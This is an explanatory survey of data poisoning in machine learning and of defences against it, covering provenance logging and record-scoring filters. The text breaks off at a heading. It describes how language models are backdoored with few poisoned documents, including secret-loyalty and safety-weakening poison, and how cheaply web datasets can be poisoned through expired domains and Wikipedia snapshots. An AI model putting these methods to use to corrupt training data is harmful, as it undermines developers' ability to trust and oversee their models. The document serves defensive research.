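# Defending training data against corruption: filtering records and auditing contributors

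## How training data is corrupted, and the two places to check it

Data poisoning means supplying corrupted training data to change what the trained model does. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, and the organisation that trains it rarely writes them all itself. It collects them from users, buys them from contractors or copies them from the public web, so an outsider who can add to that material may be able to alter the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms.

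A record is one training example, such as a labelled image or a prompt with its answer. A contributor is a person, account, device or organisation that supplies records. To find poisoned data, a defender can score each record and drop the suspicious ones, or judge all of a contributor's records together.

### What the attacker wants

The crudest attacks try to make a model unusable by lowering its overall accuracy. In an early case that NIST describes, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail too. Mislabeling examples can have a similar effect, though it may require changing a large share of the data. Developers usually notice this kind of damage because they track accuracy, though perhaps only after paying for the training run.

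A more careful attacker wants the model to make errors on a few chosen inputs and behave normally on all others. Overall accuracy then barely changes, and a test set is unlikely to contain the chosen inputs. The corrupted examples may also have correct labels, which is known as clean-label poisoning. For instance, makers of malware detectors train on files that anyone can submit to a shared platform, and antivirus software labels those files. An attacker there controls the file but leaves its label correct.

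Corrupted training data can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The first published example, from 2017, was an image classifier. Its makers pasted a small patch onto some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice, after which the classifier put any image bearing the patch into that class. Cinà and colleagues, whose classification NIST drew on, point out in their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) that a backdoor attack takes place partly at training time and partly at test time, when the trigger must appear in the input. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of tests in which the poisoned model behaves as the attacker wanted.

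### Where corrupted records come in

In crowd-sourced collection, many people send labelled photographs, ratings or translations, usually through accounts. The public web is a looser version of this, since most people whose text is used to train a language model never meant to contribute. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text left in public comment sections would reach a training set. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. They then simulated adding comments, to avoid touching live sites. In the simulations, 72% of the comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that carried them then passed the filters developers use to select good text. Together, these figures give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of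 reaching the training data. That is small, but it is a larger share than the 0.067% of documents that Wikipedia supplies to Dolma 3, a large open training corpus. Recording a site's address as the origin of its text would also identify the wrong party, because a comment's writer does not own the page.

In federated learning, contributors, called clients, keep their data on their own phones or hospital servers and train a copy of the model there. They send a central server only a model update, a list of numbers describing how their copy changed, and the server combines the updates using a formula called the aggregation rule. This method is used for privacy, but it means the server never sees a record. A malicious client may not even need to corrupt records, since it can write a harmful update directly.

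The remaining setting is fine-tuning, in which an existing model is trained further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The examples may come from hired contractors or from a customer who uploads a file to a company's fine-tuning service. Besides serving the aims above, corrupted data may weaken a language model's safety behaviour, so that it answers requests it would have refused before. When one customer supplies the whole file, judging the contributor is the same as judging the dataset.

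### How few records it takes

Until recently, studies of poisoned pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, often 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models seem harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. If a model is trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which is a lot for an outsider to place.

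Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training sets grew. They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making the best use of a given amount of computing. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the resulting 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

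The planted behaviour was deliberately simple. The model should produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how improbable the text is, which rises sharply for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. No attack succeeded with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size ended training with a rise above 200, even though the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the larger model's training tokens.

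The pattern held in the smaller experiments too. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model on data poisoned to make it switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model saw, largely regardless of their share of the data. A model poisoned this way scored within one percentage point of its clean counterpart on each of eight standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. In fine-tuning, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch language through OpenAI's public service, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes.

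The figure of 250 is much less certain than the finding that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly depends on the amount of clean data. In the same GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, changing the learning rate (how strongly each example alters the model) moved the number needed from 20 to 90. *SilentCall* (2026), which tested a different behaviour in a different model with 4 billion parameters, reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a backdoor, even when they made up nearly half the data. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the Souly study, cautions that nobody yet knows whether the study's pattern extends to larger models or to more harmful behaviour.

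It is also unclear whether such backdoors survive later training. When Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching model further on examples of the correct behaviour, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors from pretraining survived clean later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, although with 2,500 poisoned documents the effect was very weak and was based on a single run. A simple backdoor therefore takes few documents to plant, but one that lasts into the finished product may take many more.

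Because the harm depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents, collecting more clean data does not make the poison harmless, though it dilutes most other kinds of error. Spot checks are also very unlikely to find the poison. If the clean documents in the largest run were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one document in 620,000 was poisoned, and a team that read 10,000 at random would have had less than a 2% chance of finding one.

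Filters also face a harder target than their headline rates suggest. Suppose that an attacker gets *N* poisoned records into the pool, that a filter catches a share *r* of them, and that the backdoor needs *T* records to take hold. The filter leaves *N*(1 − *r*), so the defence works only if

*r* > 1 − *T*/*N*.

With *T* at 250 and *N* at 1,000, the filter must catch more than 75% of the poison. If the attacker raises *N* to 10,000, it must catch more than 97.5%. The defender knows neither *T* nor *N*, and the attacker can often raise *N*. This is what Hu and colleagues mean when they argue that filters need near-perfect recall, but ordinary quality filters miss a good deal of poisoned text.

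Because 250 documents is a small number, a single account can easily supply them all. If it does, they all carry that account's name, which may help the defender.

### The record and the contributor

Record scoring gives each record a suspicion score and removes those above a threshold. Its performance is measured by the true positive rate, the share of corrupted records it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of clean records it flags. The score can be based on the record's content and label, its resemblance to other records, and perhaps its effect on a model. This can be enough to catch crude mislabelling. But a corrupted clean-label record may look ordinary on its own, and then no threshold will remove it without also discarding much of the honest data.

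In a contributor audit, the defender judges all the data from one contributor together, then accepts it, gives it less weight or removes it as a group. This can reveal patterns that no single record contains, such as an odd phrase that recurs across dozens of submissions or repeated disagreement with everyone else about the same kind of image. Signs too faint to mean anything in one record can add up over fifty. The defender can also train a model with and without the whole batch and compare the results on a trusted set, a small body of data that the defender has verified.

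Wrongly rejecting a contributor discards everything that person sent, not just one record. The honest contributors who look most unusual may be the only source of data on a rare dialect or disease. Attackers can also adapt to contributor audits by hiding a few corrupted records among many clean ones from the same contributor (dilution) or by spreading corrupted records across fake accounts (a Sybil attack).

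How much of either level is visible depends on the setting:

| Setting | The record | The contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd-sourced collection | Visible in full | An account with a history of submissions |
| Public web text | Visible in full | Often only the site's address, which may not identify the writer |
| Federated learning | Hidden from the server | A client and its model updates |
| Fine-tuning on supplied data | Visible in full | A contractor, or one customer who supplied everything |

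After choosing a level, a defender must still decide when to act. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they remove suspicious examples before training, reduce their effect during training, or look for damage in the finished model. Record scoring and contributor audits mostly happen before training, but knowing who supplied what is useful at all three stages.

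### Three jobs under the name of provenance

Contributor audits depend on provenance records, which show who supplied each piece of data, when, and how it was changed afterwards. However, people now use the word "provenance" loosely for three practices that protect against different things.

An integrity check tests, usually cryptographically, whether data has changed since a known party signed or hashed it. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If the file is altered, the fingerprint no longer matches.) The check detects tampering with a dataset in storage or in transit. It doesn't detect a contributor who poisons fifty photographs and then signs them, because the signature is genuine and the files haven't changed since. The check therefore preserves whatever quality the data already had. NIST mentions provenance and integrity attestation as protection for a dataset after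 someone has cleaned it.

The contributor audit checks whether the data was good when it arrived. It needs reliable information about who sent each record, which an integrity check can help protect, but the judgement about quality is based on evidence about the data.

After a trained model misbehaves, investigators can try to trace which records caused the problem and who supplied them. NIST refers to one such technique, poison forensics, as root cause analysis. Tracing cannot prevent the first failure, but it starts from a known symptom, whereas auditors checking data before training have to look for poison without knowing what it is meant to do.

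### A running example

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to compare scoring with auditing. A developer collects 50 records from each of 1,000 contributors, for a total of 50,000, and has a complete and accurate log of who sent each one. Ten of the contributors are malicious, and every record they send is poisoned, so 500 records, or 1%, are bad. The developer also has a fairly weak record scorer, which flags 30% of the poisoned records and 5% of the clean ones.

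## Recording where each record came from

The developer in this example has a complete and accurate log, but few real datasets come with one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that audits AI datasets. The project found licensing and attribution problems across widely used collections, including ambiguous or missing details.

### What to store, and when

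A provenance record needs at least an identifier for the contributor, which lets the developer audit each contributor's records as a group and remove the group if it fails. The device and software version matter because some faults come from the software rather than the contributor. If an update to a labelling app swaps two labels, hundreds of honest contributors will submit bad records, and only the version number connects them. The time of collection lets the developer isolate records from a particular period, such as the week after someone stole an account.

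Staff also change records after they arrive by cropping images, correcting labels and translating text, and an insider could corrupt a record at any of these steps. NSA, CISA and partners' *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide from security agencies in four countries, recommends saving each lasting change as a new entry with a note of what changed. Whoever made the change should sign the new version. Auditors can then trace a bad label to either the contributor or the employee who edited it.

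The developer has to record all this at collection, because much of it can't be recovered later. A photograph doesn't show which account uploaded it, so once a team has merged and shuffled thousands of uploads into one training file, that information is lost unless someone kept it with each record. Hashing late is also risky, because if somebody has already tampered with a file, the hash will match the tampered version.

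### Hashing, signing and logging

An ordinary database of names and dates may be enough for an honest mistake. But an attacker who can alter the training data can perhaps alter the database too. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, describe a Microsoft system, VAMP, that makes such changes detectable. They adapted it from a system for authenticating images, video and audio, and it covers datasets, the software that trains a model, and the finished model. They observe that people copy training data widely and rarely have more than an MD5 hash on a website to check it against. (MD5 is an old hash function, and attackers can now construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.)

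The dataset's creator first writes a manifest, a small file that identifies the dataset and any earlier datasets it came from. The creator then hashes the data and labels with a modern function such as SHA-256 and adds the hashes to the manifest. One hash is enough for a small file, but the creator can divide a large file into chunks and hash each one, so that several computers can check the file at once.

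Next, the creator signs the manifest. They make the digital signature with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for identities online, issues a certificate linking the public key to the creator's name. If someone later changes a label, the data no longer matches the hash in the manifest, and if they replace the hash as well, the signature check fails.

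The service then writes the manifest, or its hash, to an append-only log, where no one can change or remove existing entries. It returns a receipt that lets users confirm the entry without searching the log. Stokes and colleagues point out that the log also preserves the order of entries, which a signature alone cannot do. A dishonest signer can backdate a signature by changing the computer's clock, but cannot insert an entry before existing ones.

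Before training, the developer checks the signatures, recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. When someone converts a dataset or trains a model on it, the manifest for the new dataset or model points to the earlier dataset's manifest. An investigator can follow these pointers from a model to the original sources of its data.

VAMP mainly protects whole files and datasets, or chunks of them, whereas a contributor audit needs to know about single records. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of poisoned sound data, applies the same steps at that level. For each record, the pipeline computes

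*leaf* = SHA-256(*identifier* ‖ *label* ‖ *file hashes*),

where ‖ means joining the items end to end. In a Merkle tree, the structure that the study uses, a program hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, called the root. Changing a single label changes its leaf, every value above that leaf, and the root. The developer signs the root and can publish it in an append-only log. The training program recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if it differs.

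A developer who wants to audit contributors could add the contributor's identifier and the time to each leaf, so that nobody could reassign a record to someone else without being noticed. The tree also lets a developer prove that one record belongs to the set with little computation, because the proof needs only about log₂ *N* hashes for *N* records, or about 16 for the 50,000 records in the running example.

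Stokes and colleagues assume that the computers, the log and the certificate authorities are secure. An attacker who controls the machine that computes the hashes can give it poisoned data from the start, and every later check will pass.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this content and that nobody has changed it since. If the certificate is correct and nobody has stolen the key, the signature also proves who signed. This is much firmer evidence than a suspicion score. Stokes and colleagues contrast their approach with statistical detection, which sometimes flags clean data and misses poisoned data.

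But the signature does not show that the content is sound. Suppose that all 1,000 contributors in the running example sign their records. All 50,000 signatures are valid, including the 500 on poisoned records, so a signature check has a true positive rate of zero against this attack. Stokes and colleagues aim to prevent data poisoning, but the attackers they describe are insiders and people who intercept data on a network. A malicious contributor acts earlier, while the data is being made. NSA, CISA and partners give a similar warning about content credentials, which are signed details attached to a photograph or other media file. Content credentials help establish where the file came from but can't show whether its content is true.

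Signatures are still useful against a malicious contributor, because they make it hard for the contributor to deny having sent a record or to frame somebody else. If an audit finds a suspicious pattern across one person's fifty records, the developer can be fairly confident that all fifty came from that person. To detect deleted records, the developer also needs a signed root or hash that covers the whole set, because signatures on separate records do not reveal deletions.

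### When the contributor is a website

For web data, the nearest thing to a contributor is often a domain, and domains can change owners. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten image datasets whose maintainers publish only a list of links with captions or names, so each user must download the images separately. Maintainers do this because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, but the image a user downloads may differ from the one the maintainer saw. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and put a new image at the old address, while the list of links stays the same. The researchers call this split-view poisoning.

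For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of the datasets. That is about 41,000 of the 408 million images in LAION-400M. With $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of another dataset, COYO-700M.

An attacker who buys a domain can change the images but not the captions in the list, so the researchers tested whether changing only the images could corrupt a model. They chose 1,000 images with suitable captions, replaced them in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the target image as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter label a chosen image as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

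To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They answered with only an error message, but could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. They also searched two datasets for domains that had changed owner and now served different images, and found no sign of a real attack.

Publishing a list quickly does not solve the problem. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some of the domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers took to collect the links. To guard against this, they would have needed to hash each image when they first collected it.

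Carlini and colleagues propose exactly this. The maintainer publishes a SHA-256 hash of each image as first collected, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning if the maintainer is honest and collected the image before any attack. But it also throws away images that a site has merely resized or saved in another format. The team had the original 2018 files for a dataset called Conceptual Captions 3M, and compared them with what was online in 2023:

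| Images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online and matching the original hash | 1.1 million |

A strict check would therefore have kept only a third of the dataset and discarded 1.8 million images that were still available. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that for some datasets about half the images no longer match after a year, and that sites routinely change images for harmless reasons. Perceptual hashes, which stay similar when an image changes slightly, would keep more of the data, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

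Some maintainers have acted on the warning. By the May 2024 revision of the study, image hashes were available for six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M. The researchers had also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But three large datasets that appeared after the study's first version had no hashes.

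Hashes protect only the data they cover, and only if someone checks them. One earlier LAION release included hashes of the links and captions, but these did not protect the images. Two old face datasets did include image hashes, but only one of the six popular download scripts examined for each dataset checked them. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a revised version of its largest dataset after using lists of link and image hashes to remove links to suspected child abuse material. This method is useful for removing known bad images but does not protect against new poison.

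Wikipedia poses a different problem, because its contributors are the people who edit its pages. AI developers usually train on snapshots of the site, and the English Wikipedia makes one twice a month by copying the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could insert bad text shortly before then, and the snapshot would still contain it even if a volunteer removed it from the page soon afterwards.

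The researchers used past edits, and the time volunteers took to reverse them, to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They did not edit any pages themselves. They expect the real figures to be lower because of limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive users.

A hash can't detect this poisoning, because everyone downloads the same poisoned snapshot and the hash matches. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if Wikipedia held each article for a day and then applied trusted moderators' corrections, it would catch 90% of the bad edits that volunteers eventually reverse, compared with 50% after five minutes. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. Wikipedia also keeps a public history of every edit and its time, so a developer could store the edit's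 identifier with the text and check later whether anyone had reversed it.

General web crawls have neither a trusted first copy nor moderators. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many separate sites, but leave the details to others.

### Tracking everything that enters training

An employee, or a hacker with an employee's access, may be able to put data straight into a training run. No contributor audit would catch this, because the data never came through a contributor. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), proposes that AI companies track all their training data in a tamper-proof way so that nobody can insert untracked data. For this to work, the training program would have to reject any record without a valid entry in the tracking log.

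Davidson worries mainly about secret loyalties, in which someone trains a model to advance one person's interests while hiding this from everyone else. He would combine tracking with audits of the finished model and controls that stop anyone from replacing an audited model. He suspects that frontier companies run the audits but have neither the tracking nor the controls. He calls the piece a rough research note and cites no evidence about particular companies' practices, so his suspicion is an informed guess.

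Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not track all their data by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, because capable AI systems will help build the infrastructure. That seems optimistic if progress is fast, and he too thinks companies are most likely to go without tracking if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. He also notes that they may need to start building the infrastructure well before the danger appears.

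Some attacks would still be possible even with full tracking. For example, someone with access to a half-trained model might use it to create harmless-looking data that changes the model's behaviour. Davidson suggests treating data made during training with particular caution, and using it only after tracking and vetting its source.

Government guidance now recommends many of the same measures. NSA, CISA and partners advise organisations to keep a signed, append-only database of changes to their data, so that no single party can alter it undetected. They also recommend checking a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and signing it on arrival. They suggest that buyers consider asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no *known* compromised material. Such a certificate offers little assurance against undiscovered poison, however. CISA's *New Best Practices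 Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on software bills of materials for AI, which are inventories of a product's components. According to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the recommended entries include hashes of components, the provenance and sensitivity of datasets, and the lineage of models. ABA Banking Journal's *CISA, G7 release guidance for AI software ‘ingredients list’* (2026) reports that the list is neither exhaustive nor mandatory. A buyer could use such an inventory to see which datasets went into a model. Auditing contributors requires more detailed records, which the company that collected the data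 would have to keep.

### Storage, privacy and anonymity

The hashes take up little space. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so 50,000 of them need 1.6 megabytes. Hashes for the five billion images in LAION-5B would need about 160 gigabytes, whereas the images and captions take up several hundred terabytes. Keeping the content of each edited version adds another copy. But a developer who keeps only hashes can tell that an image has changed and can't restore it.

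Privacy is a harder problem because a leaked contributor log could seriously harm people by connecting them to what they wrote or photographed, and in a medical dataset perhaps to their illnesses. An append-only log also conflicts with requests to delete personal data. NSA, CISA and partners recommend such a log only where feasible, and accept that organisations may need to delete old material.

A developer can get around this by keeping names and content in an ordinary database, where it can erase them, and putting only hashes in the permanent log. The developer should add a secret random value to each piece of personal information before hashing it. Otherwise, someone with a list of email addresses could hash them all and look for matches.

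Outsiders may also want proof of a model's origins when the data is confidential, as in healthcare. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A user can verify that a model was trained on an authorised, signed dataset without seeing the data or the model's parameters. The method avoids the heavy computation of proving every training step. Like a signature, the proof would still be valid if the authorised dataset contained poisoned records.

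Some contributors will refuse to take part if they have to give their names, and they may be the people with the rarest data. A contributor audit can use random account numbers instead, as long as all the records from one person carry the same number. However, one person may open twenty accounts, and the identity checks that would prevent this also reduce anonymity.

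## Scoring and removing single records

A developer without provenance records they trust can still examine the data itself. Most record scorers follow a procedure that *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes for classifiers. The developer fits a detector to the whole dataset, including any poison in it, discards the records the detector scores as most unusual, such as the top 5% of each class, and trains the model on the rest.

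The simplest score is distance from the centre of the class. For a record with features *x* and label *y*, it is

*s*(*x*, *y*) = ‖*x* − *μ*ᵧ‖,

where *μ*ᵧ is the average of all records with that label. Koh and colleagues tested this score and four others, including the distance to a record's fifth-nearest neighbour and the error a trained model makes on the record. All five treat unusual records as suspicious. The reasoning is that poison that closely resembles clean data should have little effect on the model, so an attacker has to send something different. Much of the later evidence about record scoring bears on whether that is true.

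### Retraining with and without the record

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), which researchers first tried on spam filters, measures harm directly. The defender trains a model on a small sample of trusted data, adds the candidate record and trains again. The defender then tests both models on verified examples. If *A*(*T*) is the accuracy after training on a sample *T*, the score of a record *z* is

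*I*(*z*) = *A*(*T*) − *A*(*T* ∪ {*z*}).

The defender averages this over several samples and rejects the record if the average exceeds a threshold. The samples must be small because a single record may noticeably change a model trained on a few dozen records but will rarely change one trained on 50,000.

RONI needs a trusted set and a lot of computing. If one training run took a minute, one comparison for each of the 50,000 records in the running example would take about 35 days on one machine. Language models take far longer to train, so retraining them once per record is infeasible. Retraining without a whole group of records at a time takes far fewer runs.

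RONI also misses attacks that don't reduce ordinary accuracy. Souly and colleagues' language-switching model did about as well as its clean counterpart on standard benchmarks, so a single poisoned example would have had no measurable impact. RONI is better suited to crude attacks, such as spam written to make a filter block legitimate mail.

### Looking inside a trained model

The later layers of a neural network produce a list of numbers, called a representation, for each record, and records that the network processes similarly tend to have similar representations. If a backdoor makes the network process poisoned records differently, their representations may stand out even when the original images or texts look ordinary.

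The spectral signatures method, published in 2018, looks for a direction in which they stand out. The defender trains a model on all the data and collects the representation *R*(*xᵢ*) of every record in a class. The defender then subtracts the class average *R̄* from each one and stacks the results in a matrix. The matrix's top singular vector, *v*, is the direction in which these centred representations vary most. The suspicion score is the squared projection on that direction:

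*sᵢ* = ((*R*(*xᵢ*) − *R̄*) · *v*)².

The defender removes the highest-scoring records, usually somewhat more than the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrains.

Suppose a class has 95 clean records, whose projections on *v* average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and five poisoned records that all project to 10. The average over the class is 0.5, so each poisoned record scores 9.5², or about 90, while the clean records score 1.25 on average, and the poisoned records are easy to find. But if the poisoned records projected to 1, they would each score 0.9, slightly less than the average clean record. The method therefore works only if the poisoned records are numerous enough and different enough to account for much of the variation in their class.

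Activation clustering uses the same representations but sorts them into groups. For each class, the defender reduces the representations to a few dimensions and runs a standard algorithm that divides the records into two clusters. A class with no poison should split into two fairly similar halves. If one cluster is much smaller than the other, or sits well apart from it, the defender inspects or removes it. However, the algorithm always finds two clusters, and clean data can also split unevenly. For instance, a class of dog pictures might divide into photographs and drawings, and the defender could discard all the drawings.

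Both methods normally require a full training run before filtering and another afterwards. A defender can avoid the first run by taking representations from a public model, though these may not show how the poison affects the defender's own model. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) argues that spectral and activation filters depend on poison lying far from clean data, and that attackers can defeat them by designing poison that lies closer.

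### Reading the text

For text, a defender can often avoid training altogether. A perplexity filter scores each record with an existing language model. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Unfortunately, a rare dialect or a table of part numbers may score as high as gibberish, while fluent poison scores low.

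Quality filters are classifiers trained to tell well-written text from junk. Many language model developers already run them to improve their data, so using them against poison takes almost no extra computation. A word-frequency filter, which takes even less, compares how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a clean reference dataset, then flags records containing words that are unusually common in the suspect data.

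The most flexible scorer is a language model acting as a judge. The defender writes instructions describing what to look for, and the model reads each record and accepts, rejects or rates it. A judge can recognise a harmful instruction in wording that no word list would cover. But the instructions must give some idea of what counts as suspicious, and the model has to read every record. At 300 tokens per record, the running example comes to 15 million tokens, which is affordable, but a pretraining dataset may be a million times larger.

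| Scorer | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reject on Negative Impact | Trusted data for training and testing | At least one training run per record |
| Spectral signatures | Labels or other groups, and a rough idea of the poison rate | One extra training run |
| Activation clustering | Labels or other groups | One extra training run |
| Perplexity filter | An existing language model | One pass of the model over each record |
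| Quality filter | A trained classifier | One pass of a small model over each record |
| Word-frequency filter | A clean reference dataset | Counting words |
| Language-model judge | Instructions on what to look for | One pass of a large model over each record |

### What a weak scorer does to the running example

In the running example, 500 of the 50,000 records are poisoned. The scorer flags 30% of the poisoned records and 5% of the clean ones, with these results:

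| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 150 | 350 |
| Clean | 2,475 | 47,025 |

Only 150 of the 2,625 flagged records are poisoned, so fewer than 6% of the flags are correct. If the developer removes everything flagged, 350 poisoned records remain, and the poisoned share of the data falls from 1% to 0.74%. If the backdoor needs 250 poisoned records to work, as it did in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the attack still succeeds.

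Most of the flags are wrong because clean records are so much more common. If a share *π* of the records is poisoned, and the scorer has a true positive rate *r* and a false positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are right, called the precision, is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

The false positive rate in the running example would have to fall from 5% to 0.3%, with no loss of true positives, for half the flags to be correct. Rarer poison makes this much harder. The largest run by Souly and colleagues had one poisoned document in 620,000. At that rate, even a scorer that caught all the poison and flagged just 1% of the clean documents would raise about 6,200 false alarms for each correct flag.

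A developer could accept low precision and remove all the flagged records anyway. Losing 5% of a large dataset at random does little harm, but scorers flag unusual records, which may be most of what the developer has on a rare subject. Having people check each flag would save those records, but the reviewers would have to read about 17 clean records for every poisoned one. They also wouldn't find the 350 poisoned records that the scorer missed.

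Adding a second scorer helps if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, removing every record that either scorer flags would leave 245 poisoned records, just under the 250 the attacker needs. It would also remove about 4,800 clean records. In practice, the errors may well overlap, because many scorers detect the same kinds of oddity.

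### Poison that filters catch

Filters can work very well on poison with an obvious mark. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested its filters on a published backdoor dataset in which every poisoned record contained the same made-up word. A word-frequency filter caught all of these records and flagged no clean ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini, used as a judge, also caught them all but flagged 6% of the clean records. Some of those flags seem reasonable, since the researchers attribute them to records that showed bad behaviour without containing the made-up word.

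They then tried two published datasets in which the poison was less obvious, this time giving the filters information about the attack. The judge caught every poisoned record in both datasets, while the word-frequency filter caught all of them in one and none in the other. In another check, a GPT-5 judge given a description of a hidden code and its key removed all 1,035 records containing the code and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. A judge can therefore be extremely accurate when given a description of what to look for, but a defender rarely has this information before training.

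Quality filters have had similar success. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned pretraining text so that a dataset's owner could later tell whether someone had trained a model on it. A quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every poisoned text as low quality, but the researchers hadn't tried to disguise the texts, and their printed example is a jumble of unrelated words. They don't report how much clean text the classifier would reject. They also measured the poison's perplexity, which averaged 8.6 and never fell below 6.2, and concluded that a perplexity filter would work too. But they give no perplexity figures for clean text, so a defender can't tell where to set the threshold.

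A judge can also rate records instead of simply accepting or rejecting them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each training set and rate how concerning they were, from 1 to 5. They then checked how many of the conversations with the top rating were really poisoned:

| Poisoned share of the dataset | Rated 5 out of 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
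|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

These precisions are much higher than in the running example, but they are based on very few conversations. The formula predicts the decline as poison becomes rarer, even if the judge recognises it equally well. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation would be enough to start an investigation. A judge suits this purpose because an alarm does not need to find every poisoned record. But if only one record in several thousand is bad, a sample of 100 is unlikely to contain any poison.

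### Thresholds that do not carry over

A defender usually sets the threshold on one clean dataset and applies it to another, which can fail badly. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested this in *Insider Training*, a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. They tuned two filters on general-purpose instructions and applied them to a clean collection of harmful prompts, the kind developers use to teach models to refuse. One filter counted words, and the other, a semantic filter, measured whether each record's meaning was closer to the suspect data or to clean reference data.

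| Intended false positive rate | Semantic filter | Word-frequency filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 77.6% |

The word-frequency filter would have removed more than three-quarters of a clean dataset, even at its loosest setting. The dataset's prompts were unusual compared with the reference data, and the filter could not distinguish unusual prompts from malicious ones. The researchers conclude that a defender must consider each dataset's purpose when setting these filters.

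Accuracy on poisoned data varied almost as much. The team tested prompts meant to give a model a favourable attitude towards either turkeys (the bird) or the United Kingdom. In a dataset where a quarter of the prompts were poisoned, the semantic filter caught 68% of the turkey prompts and flagged 1% of the clean ones. On a comparable UK dataset, it caught only 6% of the poisoned prompts, probably because ordinary instruction data often mentions the UK, whereas the turkey prompts formed a tight group far from everything else. Testing the filter only on the turkey data would have greatly overstated how well it worked.

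### Attackers who know the filter

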